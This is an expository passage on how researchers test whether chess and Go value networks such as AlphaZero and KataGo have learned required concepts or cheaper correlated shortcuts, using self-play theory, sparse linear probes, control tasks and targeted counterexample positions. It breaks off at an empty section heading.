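# Testing whether chess and Go value networks have learned the right concepts

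## Value networks, concepts and shortcuts

A value network is a neural network that estimates who will win from a given position in a board game. Programs that combine such a network with look-ahead play chess and Go far better than any human. The network can make good estimates by computing something the outcome depends on, such as whether some stones can escape capture, or by computing a simpler pattern that gives the same answer in almost every position from its training games. Ordinary match results look the same in both cases. Researchers have tried to tell them apart by reading the numbers inside networks, composing strange positions, training opponents to look for blunders, and altering a network's computation while it runs.

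### Training by self-play

Most of the networks in this research follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network with two outputs, (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position. The policy head produces p, a probability for each possible move. The value head produces v, a number estimating the game's result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

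A Monte Carlo tree search then uses both heads to choose a move. It follows one line of play after another from the current position, favouring moves that the policy head rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet tried often. Each position it examines counts as a visit. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) allowed 800 of these simulated lines per move when training the chess network they studied. The visit counts at the end of the search give a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it takes look-ahead into account.

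Training starts from random weights θ. The program plays both sides of a game, the rules determine z at the end, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value head towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy head towards the output of the search, and the third penalises large weights. The updated network then plays the next games. For each game they studied, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion samples. KataGo works in much the same way. It was the strongest public Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) examined it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It has extra outputs, such as a prediction of which player will own each point of the board, which speed up training but play no part in choosing moves.

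The formula contains no term for king safety or for counting stones correctly. What teaches the value head is the gap between its estimate and a game result, averaged over the positions that self-play happens to produce. If d(s) is the share of training positions that are s, the value part of the expected loss is

Σ d(s) · E[(z − v(s))² | s],

and the v(s) that minimises it is the average result of the training games that pass through s. That is a fact about the current players, and perfect play might give a different one. McGrath and colleagues let the program resign in 80% of its training games once the value head put its expected score at 5% or less, so in some lost-looking positions the value head helped to write its own labels. The other 20% of games ran to the end, which leaves some check on those verdicts.

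Rare positions add little to the same sum, so training puts little pressure on the network to judge them correctly. The squared error on a position is at most 4, because both z and v lie between −1 and +1. A class of positions that makes up a fraction ε of the training data can therefore add at most 4ε to the average loss, which is 0.004 for one position in a thousand. Positions that never occur in training add nothing, and the network's output on them is a by-product of what it learned from other positions.

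Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured this effect in Connect Four, a game small enough for a solver to compute the true value of each position. Positions in self-play followed a power law, with the nth most common appearing roughly in proportion to 1/n^α, for α between about 0.8 and 1.0. The value head's error against the solver tended to grow as positions became rarer, even though rarer positions were easier for the solver, whose computing time fell exponentially with frequency rank. The networks and the game were small, and the study ranked individual positions. In Go, nearly every position past the opening is new, so the relevant frequency is how often a kind of position occurs, which is harder to measure.

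Self-play does not reliably correct such mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but they found that real Go programs fall well short of it. Both players in self-play use the same network, so if it misjudges a kind of position, neither player has any particular reason to steer towards one and exploit the mistake. Designers add randomness to the early moves and to the search to widen the range of games, but the games still stay close to the moves the network already rates highly.

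### Some rules of Go

To follow the chess experiments, readers need to know only how the pieces move and what checkmate is. The Go experiments require a few more terms, which the British Go Association's *How to Play* defines plainly. Players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Stones do not move once placed. A *liberty* is an empty point next to a stone along a grid line (diagonals do not count). Stones of one colour that touch along the lines share their liberties and are captured together. The Association calls such a chain a *string* and uses "group" for a looser cluster, but researchers commonly call the chain a *group* too, and the word has that meaning here.

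A player *captures* a group by filling its last liberty, and takes all of its stones off the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning that the opponent can capture it on the next turn. An *eye* is an empty space inside a group. The usual rules forbid a move that leaves the player's own stone without liberties unless the move captures something, so an opponent cannot fill an eye while the group has another liberty elsewhere. A group with two separate eyes is *alive*, or permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once. A group is *dead* if it cannot make two eyes and living enemy groups have cut it off. Its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game, since the opponent does not need to capture them.

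Sometimes two neighbouring groups both lack two eyes and race to capture each other. In the simplest races, counting liberties is enough to work out who wins. If both groups have four, the side that moves first wins, but if one has five and the other four, the side with five wins whoever moves first. Miscounting by one liberty can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a large group survives, and so about who is winning the game.

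### What counts as a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function from the network's input to a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others score how freely the pieces can move, or reproduce the whole evaluation of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022), which studies the connection game Hex, uses a stricter definition. It defines a concept as a useful pattern that recurs across boards, and understanding a concept as both recognising it and exploiting it in play. The looser definition suits the present question better because it covers both a correct liberty count and a faulty one that goes wrong on one board in ten thousand, and the difficulty is telling these two functions apart.

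Human players have named many such functions, but a named function isn't necessarily important. The bishop pair is a useful summary of experience, but the rules of chess don't refer to it, and a perfect evaluation could leave it out. No correct evaluation can ignore whether the king is in checkmate. The same is true of liberties in Go, because the rule of capture refers to them directly. A concept is required, in this sense, if there are two legal positions that differ in the concept, are otherwise as similar as the rules allow, and have different correct results. An evaluator that treats the two positions alike must get one of them wrong. This requirement constrains a network's answers but not how it computes them. A network could in principle judge the fate of every group correctly without representing a liberty count anywhere. The function a trained network actually computes may be one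 that no player has ever named.

Liberties also show how starting from a human term can lead researchers to look for the wrong concept. David Wu, the creator of KataGo and a strong Go player, expects networks to track mainly what players call *fighting liberties*, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. For example, a group may have two literal liberties, one of them an eye. If an opponent's stone on the other liberty would be in atari unless the opponent first played a move to connect it, capture takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties. The count can also depend on the enemy group, such as four against one neighbour and six against another, and in some repeating fights it is not a whole number. A researcher who looks for the literal count may therefore find a poor match in a network that computes the more useful fighting count. A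 change of one literal liberty may also leave the fighting count unchanged, in which case the value estimate should not change either. Wu advised studying eyes first, because a network only has to count them up to two.

### Shortcuts and two ways to test for them

The term "shortcut" comes from work on image and language models. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under other conditions. One of their examples is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. In another, they trained a small network to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the pictures by location. New pictures with the same arrangement could not reveal this, because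 shape and location predicted the same label. When the arrangement changed, accuracy dropped to chance.

For a board game the idea takes a simple form. Let c be a required concept and s some other function of the position. Then s is a correlated shortcut for c if

P(c(x) ≠ s(x)) = ε under the training distribution, with ε tiny,

while the same probability is large on some rare set of positions R. Compare two evaluators that are identical except that one uses c and the other s. They can disagree only where c and s disagree, so by the earlier argument their average squared errors differ by at most 4ε. If s needs fewer layers or smaller weights, that slight advantage of c may not be enough to make training prefer it. Wu puts one such case, large circular groups in Go whose survival is in doubt, at probably less than 0.1% of games, so that a simple counting method which breaks down only there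 would work more than 99.9% of the time. Ordinary test positions are of little help at these rates. If ε is one in a thousand, a thousand of them will contain on average a single position where c and s differ.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that shortcuts have no agreed formal definition, then offer their own. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. This definition fits the hospital marker on an X-ray better than it fits games, where a near-copy of the liberty count need not add any information to the true count and appeals because it takes less computation. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a core feature, any classifier that is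 sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to that feature. No practical chess or Go network is perfect, so saying that one "uses shortcuts" conveys very little until someone specifies the shortcut s and finds the positions where it differs from the core feature c.

Their definition does point to a way of finding out. It sorts pairs of inputs into those where one feature differs while the other agrees, and those where the reverse holds. For games this gives two tests:

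- *Sensitivity.* Change the required concept and hold the correlate fixed. The value should change.
- *Invariance.* Change the correlate and hold the required concept fixed. The value should stay where it was.

Suppose large groups in the training games almost always live, and a network has learned to rely on size. A sensitivity test would destroy one of a large living group's two eyes, leaving its size about the same, and check that the evaluation changes. An invariance test would add stones to the group without touching its eyes or changing who ought to win, and check that the evaluation stays about the same. The network would fail both tests because it tracks size, whereas an evaluator that tracks life and death would pass them.

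Good pairs of positions are hard to build. The correct result has to be known for both positions. The concept also has to matter in them, because if one side is forty points ahead, the death of a small group should hardly change the value. Changing one concept can also change another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving that queen out of danger puts the king in check, so the two positions differ in two respects instead of the intended one.

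### Four separate claims

"The network has learned the concept" can mean any of the following, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for the rest:

- A researcher can read the concept from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.
- The network computes the concept correctly in every position, rare ones included.
- The network's output depends on what it has computed.
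- The program plays the right moves where the concept matters.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have already made some of these distinctions. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the task, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. A state can have the first three properties and still have no effect on behaviour. Harding's criteria for representation, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, likewise require both that activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information for its task. Researchers usually read out a concept with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish the concept from a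 confounder, and that a successful probe does not show how the concept relates to the network's output.

Correctness must be assessed separately from information because information is a matter of correlation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person's visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but they still reach to the wrong side. In a game network, a probe for c trained on ordinary positions can score nearly perfectly on activations that encode s, because s equals c in nearly all those positions. Showing that the network's output depends on those activations does not establish correctness either. A faulty liberty count does more damage if the value head relies heavily on it than if nothing downstream uses it.

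A program's moves are less direct evidence of what its value head has learned, because they also depend on the search. The search applies the rules exactly, so when a line of play fills a group's last liberty, it removes the stones whatever the value head estimated beforehand. A program can therefore find the right move in a position its value head misjudges, if the search reaches the capture. It can also miss a winning move when its value head judges every position correctly, because the policy head gives that move so little probability that the search barely visits it. Lovering and colleagues accordingly treat success in composed test positions as necessary but not sufficient for having a concept.

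## Probing chess and Go networks for human concepts

Search can hide what a value head has learned, so many researchers look for concepts in the network's activations rather than in the program's moves, usually with a linear probe. McGrath and colleagues ran the largest such study, probing AlphaZero's chess network for about 200 concepts. Studies of other chess and Go networks have used close variants of their method.

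### How a sparse linear probe works

AlphaZero's chess network takes in 7,616 numbers that encode the current position, the seven before it and details such as castling rights. It passes them through 20 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations, 256 per square. The policy head and the value head both take the last layer's output as input.

To find out whether a layer carries a concept c, McGrath and colleagues

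1. drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicate positions;
2. sampled 100,000 positions for training the probe, and 30,000 each for tuning and testing it;
3. computed c for each position with a short program;
4. ran the network on each position with its weights frozen, and recorded the layer's activations z;
5. fitted a weighted sum of those activations to the values of c.

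The data for each yes/no concept had equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. Some concepts are rare, so this balancing cut the smallest training set to 50,363 positions.

The weighted sum is g(z) = wᵀz + b, with one weight for each activation and a constant b. For a yes/no concept, the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The fit minimises

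(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − c(xₙ))² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|),

where xₙ is the nth position and zₙ its activations. The first term is the average squared error. The second is an L1 penalty: ‖w‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, so every weight has a cost, and the fit sets a weight to exactly zero unless its activation reduces the error enough to cover that cost. The resulting probe is *sparse*, meaning that it uses only a small share of the activations. Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidents of the training positions. McGrath and colleagues also wanted a probe too simple to work out complex relationships of its own, so that a good score would reflect the network's work. They chose λ for each probe by trying two or three values on the tuning positions.

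The score comes from the test positions. For numerical concepts it is

r² = 1 − Σ (c − g)² / Σ (c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For yes/no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so coin-flipping scores 0.

A high probe score is evidence that a network has computed a concept only if the same probe does poorly on the raw board. The number of pieces a player has is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe can recover it from the board or from any layer, trained or untrained. Check cannot be written as a weighted sum over separate squares, because a bishop gives check only if the enemy king is on the same diagonal with nothing in between. If a probe detects check poorly from the board but well from a middle layer, the layers in between have combined information from different squares.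 The board determines all of these concepts, so the network cannot add information about them, but it can make them easier for a linear model to extract. McGrath and colleagues also probed an untrained network and used random numbers as targets to test whether the scores came from the probing method itself.

### Concepts in AlphaZero's layers

They took 93 of their concepts from Stockfish 8, whose hand-written evaluation adds up separate scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether the player to move is in check, has a pinned knight or can capture the enemy queen. They fitted a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and repeated this for networks saved at many points in a million-step training run. They then plotted the probes' scores against depth and training time in what they call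 "what-when-where plots".

For the first 16,000 training steps, the network's activations barely predicted Stockfish's total score, which is a full hand-written evaluation of the position. From 64,000 steps on, a sparse weighted sum of the activations after ten layers accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in that score (r² above 0.75). Probe scores for many other concepts began to climb at around 32,000 steps. A second training run, from different random weights, produced much the same plots.

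Scores for check, queen captures and threats rose gradually over the early layers, partly because each step in the network combines a square only with its immediate neighbours. A bishop in one corner therefore can't affect the activations in another until several layers later. McGrath and colleagues found matching evidence without using labels, by splitting the activations into recurring patterns. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of three squares or fewer, and longer moves appeared deeper in the network. A pattern in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square.

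One concept that McGrath and colleagues defined themselves, mate threat, is true if the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. The probe's score for this concept kept rising through the whole network, which they take as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search. This result is stronger than the one for Stockfish's total score, because the rules of chess determine whether a mate threat exists, whereas Stockfish's score also reflects its programmers' judgement.

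In well-trained networks, the probe scores for threats, material and imbalance (a Stockfish term that compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight) peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. A successful probe in a middle layer therefore does not show whether the information reaches the value head.

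Other concepts never scored well, especially those about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's only bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty is part of the reason. In their hypothetical example, the network marks a capturable queen with a positive activation on the queen's square, so the information is spread over 64 activations. The penalty may leave the probe with weights only on the squares where queens are most often capturable. The probe would then miss captures elsewhere, even though the network had marked them. Probe errors on rare positions are therefore weak evidence that the network is wrong about those positions.

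A probe's largest errors can reveal problems with the labels. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score missed by most, the worst 0.05% of the test set, or about 15 positions. In 12 of them, the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Their explanation is that Stockfish's search continues through a sequence of captures before it applies the hand-written evaluation, so the evaluation can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. If so, the network was right in these positions and the label was wrong. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that they examined in this way, so they had not picked it as a striking case. The two evaluations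 agreed closely overall, and the average score did not reveal that they differed by a queen in about one position in 2,500.

### Concepts and the value head's output

To relate the concepts to the value head, McGrath and colleagues ran a regression in the opposite direction. They predicted the network's value v from a list of concept values **c**, using

v̂ = tanh(wᵀ**c** + b),

where tanh keeps the estimate between −1 and 1. They minimised the average absolute error, having found that squared error made the pieces look less valuable than they were.

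McGrath and colleagues first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. They then used six Stockfish scores, rescaled so that the weights were comparable. In the journal version, published in 2022, they averaged over three training runs. The weights for material and space were distinguishable from zero by 2,000 steps, but those for king safety, threats and mobility were not until after 8,000. These three weights became large only from 32,000 steps on, about when probes began to read many concepts well. Imbalance received a small weight that soon fell back to roughly zero. Probes could read imbalance from early layers but not from the last shared layer, so the network seems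 to compute something related to it that the value head does not use directly.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, provided a partly independent check. Before seeing any of these results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 steps in all 100 games, which he attributed mainly to a better grasp of material. He thought the next two stages differed mostly in king safety. His order matches that of the regression weights, which makes it less likely that the order is an artefact of Stockfish's definitions.

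None of this shows that the network uses the concepts. McGrath and colleagues write that their probes measure a correlation "and not causation in any forms", and the same applies to the regression. A positive weight on king safety means that v tends to be higher when Stockfish's king-safety score is higher and the other five scores are equal. A value head that only counted defenders near the king could also produce that weight, but it would misjudge positions where the king has many defenders and they are badly placed.

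### A network that only evaluates

McGrath and colleagues probed 20 layers of AlphaZero, all of which are shared by its policy and value heads, so a concept found there may be used to choose moves and not to estimate the value. Stockfish avoids this ambiguity because the small network it has used since version 12 outputs only an evaluation. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied version 14.1, which still contained the older hand-written evaluation, so they could compare it with the network on the same 100,000 positions.

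Their probes used ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and so shrinks them all without setting most of them to zero. They compared probes on the network's input with probes on its first hidden layer. They did not probe later layers because those are heavily compressed and split into eight versions for different numbers of pieces. Every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer. The gain differed most between "winnable", a correction for endings that are hard to win despite extra material, and "space", a measure of safe central squares. The score for winnable more than quadrupled, while the score for space hardly changed.

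Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values to measure how much each hand-written concept contributes to the network's evaluation. A concept's Shapley value is the r² it adds to a linear prediction of the evaluation, averaged over all combinations of the other concepts. Material contributed the most to both the network's evaluation and the hand-written one. King safety contributed 0.086 to the hand-written evaluation but only 0.019 to the network's. They write that all the concepts together explained less than half the variation in the network's output, although the contributions they list add up to about 0.75. Either figure leaves much of the network's evaluation unexplained by the hand-written concepts.

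Pálsson and Björnsson infer that the network has found its own, better measure of king safety, despite the low probe score for that concept. They looked at positions in which the network and Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function gave a clear advantage to different sides. The hand-written function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once, while the network judged such attacks more realistically. Without any search, the network also picked up forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, some of them several moves away. They infer from this that a network can learn such tactics without being trained to choose moves. These inferences rest on reading individual positions, and the probes had no label for the better measure. The low score in this case reflects Stockfish's definition of king safety more than the network's grasp of it. Even a high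 score may not mean that a concept is important. *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, Pálsson's 2024 thesis on explaining game-playing programs, found that probe scores and importance were only moderately correlated.

### Go terms from players' comments

Go has no counterpart to Stockfish's list of hand-written scores, and many of its terms are hard to define in code. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from human commentary instead. They collected 9,524 games on full-sized boards, with 458,182 comments on the moves by volunteer reviewers. For each position with a comment, they recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment and, as controls, which of 60 ordinary words, such as "white", "should" and "hope".

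They probed two networks that choose moves. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at the level of a strong amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program trained by self-play like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict whether the comment on a position used a given word. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random one whose comment does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each word, they kept the score from the best layer.

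| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| atari | one liberty left | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| alive | safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. The scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97 across words, though the networks differed in design, training and strength. One control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues attribute this to the word's correlation with Go concepts. The result also shows that a probe can score highly on a word that names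 no feature of the board.

The words closest to the rules, such as "atari", "eye" and "alive", have modest scores, but this is weak evidence about the networks. The labels record only what reviewers found worth discussing, and thousands of obvious eyes go unmentioned. Tomlin and colleagues therefore wrote explicit rules for four patterns: eyes, walls, cuts (moves that separate two groups) and ladders (chases that can run across the whole board). Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on the self-play network, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the words. The pattern probes did best in early layers, and the word probes did best in later ones.

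Scores this high show agreement with the rules as written. The rule for eyes requires an empty region with no enemy stones, so it misses any eye that still contains dead enemy stones. A network that also missed these eyes would score better against this label than one that handled them correctly. The ladder rule marks moves that start or continue a ladder but does not determine who wins it, which a value estimate would need. Ladders were still the hardest of the four patterns to detect in the activations, and the imitation network often misplayed them. That network receives stones already sorted by their number of liberties, so its activations could contain liberty counts that it never had to learn.

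*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies similar probes to networks trained to reproduce human play at different skill levels. Human concepts were readable in these networks too, and many were easier to read in those that imitated stronger players. Simpler concepts were most readable in early layers, while complex ones emerged later. Human concepts therefore appear whether a network learns from people or from its own games, and they tend to become clearer as play improves. But because many abilities improve together, it isn't possible to tell from this trend which concepts the stronger play depends on.

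### Concepts missing from the human list

A probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. In the AlphaZero study, scores for most concepts stopped rising about halfway through the network, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that their list mainly covered concepts computed in the earlier layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the later layers for concepts that nobody had named.

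They started from AlphaZero's search. In a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If the preferred line passes through positions with activations z₁⁺, z₂⁺, … and a rejected line through positions with activations z₁⁻, z₂⁻, …, a concept behind the preference might be a direction v in the space of activations that scores higher along the preferred line. They looked for the sparsest such direction:

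minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branch off later, to narrow down the solutions. They chose starting positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because simple ideas would be unlikely to account for the difference between them.

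Most of the directions were of little use, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. For the first, they collected positions that exemplified a direction and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves in them as the final version. They trained the earlier version on these positions and kept the direction if the earlier version then agreed with the final one more often in new examples. They also compared this gain with the gain from training on random AlphaZero positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter removed 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only directions that activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than activations from human games.

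Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from human games and 17,184 from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied at layer 19. They found 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, although the human positions were very slightly more varied as inputs. McGrath and colleagues had trained and tested their earlier probes entirely on human games. This kept the data fixed while the network changed, but some of the variation in AlphaZero's own games may have been absent from the test.

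Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the new concepts from examples. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample was small, the puzzles varied in difficulty and the examples may simply have primed the players to look for odd moves. The grandmasters also had no comparison group, whereas the network students were compared with networks trained on random positions.

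One puzzle illustrates what a fixed list of concepts leaves out. A grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. After the sacrifice, White stands better if the pawn is on h6 but is lost otherwise. Stockfish's terms for material, space and king safety each describe part of this plan, but none describes the connection between the pawn move and the sacrifice.

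The method is limited as a test of whether a network's concepts are right, because it relies on AlphaZero's own judgment. AlphaZero's search supplies the preferred lines, its policy head trains and grades the student, and its move is treated as the correct answer to each puzzle. If AlphaZero consistently misjudged some kind of position, the faulty idea could produce a direction, pass both filters and be taught to a grandmaster as an improvement.

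### Rare positions in a held-out test

These studies are strong evidence that networks that play well contain human concepts or closely related ones. Probes found these concepts in chess and Go networks, in deep and shallow ones, and after both self-play and imitation learning. The probes predicted many of the concepts much more accurately from trained layers than from the board, so the networks' computation must have made those concepts more accessible. The labels for a few concepts, such as check and mate threats, follow exactly from the rules.

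Such scores barely register the difference between a required concept c and a correlated shortcut s. If a layer encodes only s, and the two differ in one test position in a thousand, a probe for a yes/no concept can still score 0.998. In a test set of 30,000 positions, about 30 would reveal the mistake, mixed in with all the errors that come from the probe's simplicity. If c is a number and s misses it by k standard deviations in the rare positions, then

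r² = 1 − εk²,

where ε is the share of positions in which they differ. With ε at one in a thousand and k = 3, r² is 0.991. The probe for Stockfish's total score, one of the successes, left up to a quarter of the variation unexplained, which is room for a flaw of that size more than 25 times over.

Testing the probe on held-out positions does not remove confounders, because those positions come from the same collection of games and any confounder carries over to them. Balancing the yes/no concepts gives more weight to positions where a rare concept is present, but not to positions where the concept and its shortcut disagree. A more demanding test would score the probe separately on positions where they disagree. Another option is to use positions from outside ordinary games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed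 a network on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

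## Checking probes against controls and against play

A probe can score highly on a concept that plays no part in a network's evaluations. The probe may compute the concept on its own from activations that still contain most of the board. The concept may be so simple that a probe could read it from the raw board. The activations may contain only a correlate of the concept, or the network may compute the concept but not use it. Researchers have a check for each problem, and they tried most of these checks on language models first.

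### How much the probe does itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a *control task* by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and using that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

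| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with the large hidden layer beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real labels and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so its slight advantage on the real labels may come from memorising. Shrinking either probe raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy.

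Selectivity depends on more than the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is one that simply memorises, making the task very unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when random activations replaced trained ones, so the control score also depends on the network. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing different probes on the same activations.

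Control tasks complement the baselines that McGrath and colleagues used in chess, the raw board and an untrained network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors labelled 96.3% of words correctly, within one percentage point of probes on the trained layers. Neither baseline rules out that a probe is reading a shortcut correlated with the concept. A network has to learn such a shortcut too, so a probe that reads it from trained layers can easily beat both baselines.

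A simple probe can miss a concept that a network does represent, as Pálsson and Björnsson showed in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it, which it learned to do almost perfectly. During training, they probed the 32 numbers for whether White had a queen and whether it was on its starting square. The linear probe's accuracy rose and then fell, even though the same facts became easier to read from the reconstructed board or stayed perfectly readable there. The 32 numbers must have contained the facts, but in a form that a weighted sum could not extract. A probe with two small hidden layers tracked them much better. A low linear score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, especially in a small network that has to compress its input.

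### Positions where concept and shortcut disagree

Researchers can also test a probe on positions chosen so that the concept and a suspected shortcut disagree. Suppose a yes/no concept c and a shortcut s agree on 99.9% of positions. A random test set of 10,000 positions contains about ten where they disagree, so a probe that perfectly tracks s instead of c scores about 99.9%. On 200 positions where c and s disagree, the same probe scores zero.

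Real probes also make errors of their own, which can hide the difference completely in a random test set. Suppose a probe recovers whatever the layer encodes with 98% accuracy. It scores 98% on average if the layer encodes c. If the layer encodes s, it scores

0.999 × 0.98 + 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 97.9%.

The gap of about 0.1 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of a score on 10,000 positions, which is about 0.14 points. On the 200 chosen positions, the probe would get about 196 right if the layer encoded the concept c and about 4 if it encoded the shortcut s. The test covers only shortcuts that someone has thought of.

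A score near zero still has two explanations. The network may lack c, or it may encode both c and s while the probe relies on s. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show why a probe would rely on s even when c is available. Suppose one activation, p, is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and another, m, does the same for the shortcut. In the probe's training positions, the two always agree. A probe that uses only p classifies every position correctly, and each position lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary between yes and no. A probe that weights p and m equally is also always correct, but each position lies at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Common training methods lead to the larger distance, so the probe uses both activations. In a rare position where p and m disagree, they cancel out and the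 probe can only guess, although p alone would give the right answer. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can rely on m even when m is wrong in some training positions, as long as those positions are not the ones closest to the boundary.

One remedy is to put some of the disagreement positions into the probe's training set and test it on others. If it still fails, a probe of that kind probably can't read c from the network. If it succeeds, we still need to check that the same probe fails on an untrained network, because with enough of these examples the probe might learn c by itself.

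### Information that the network does not use

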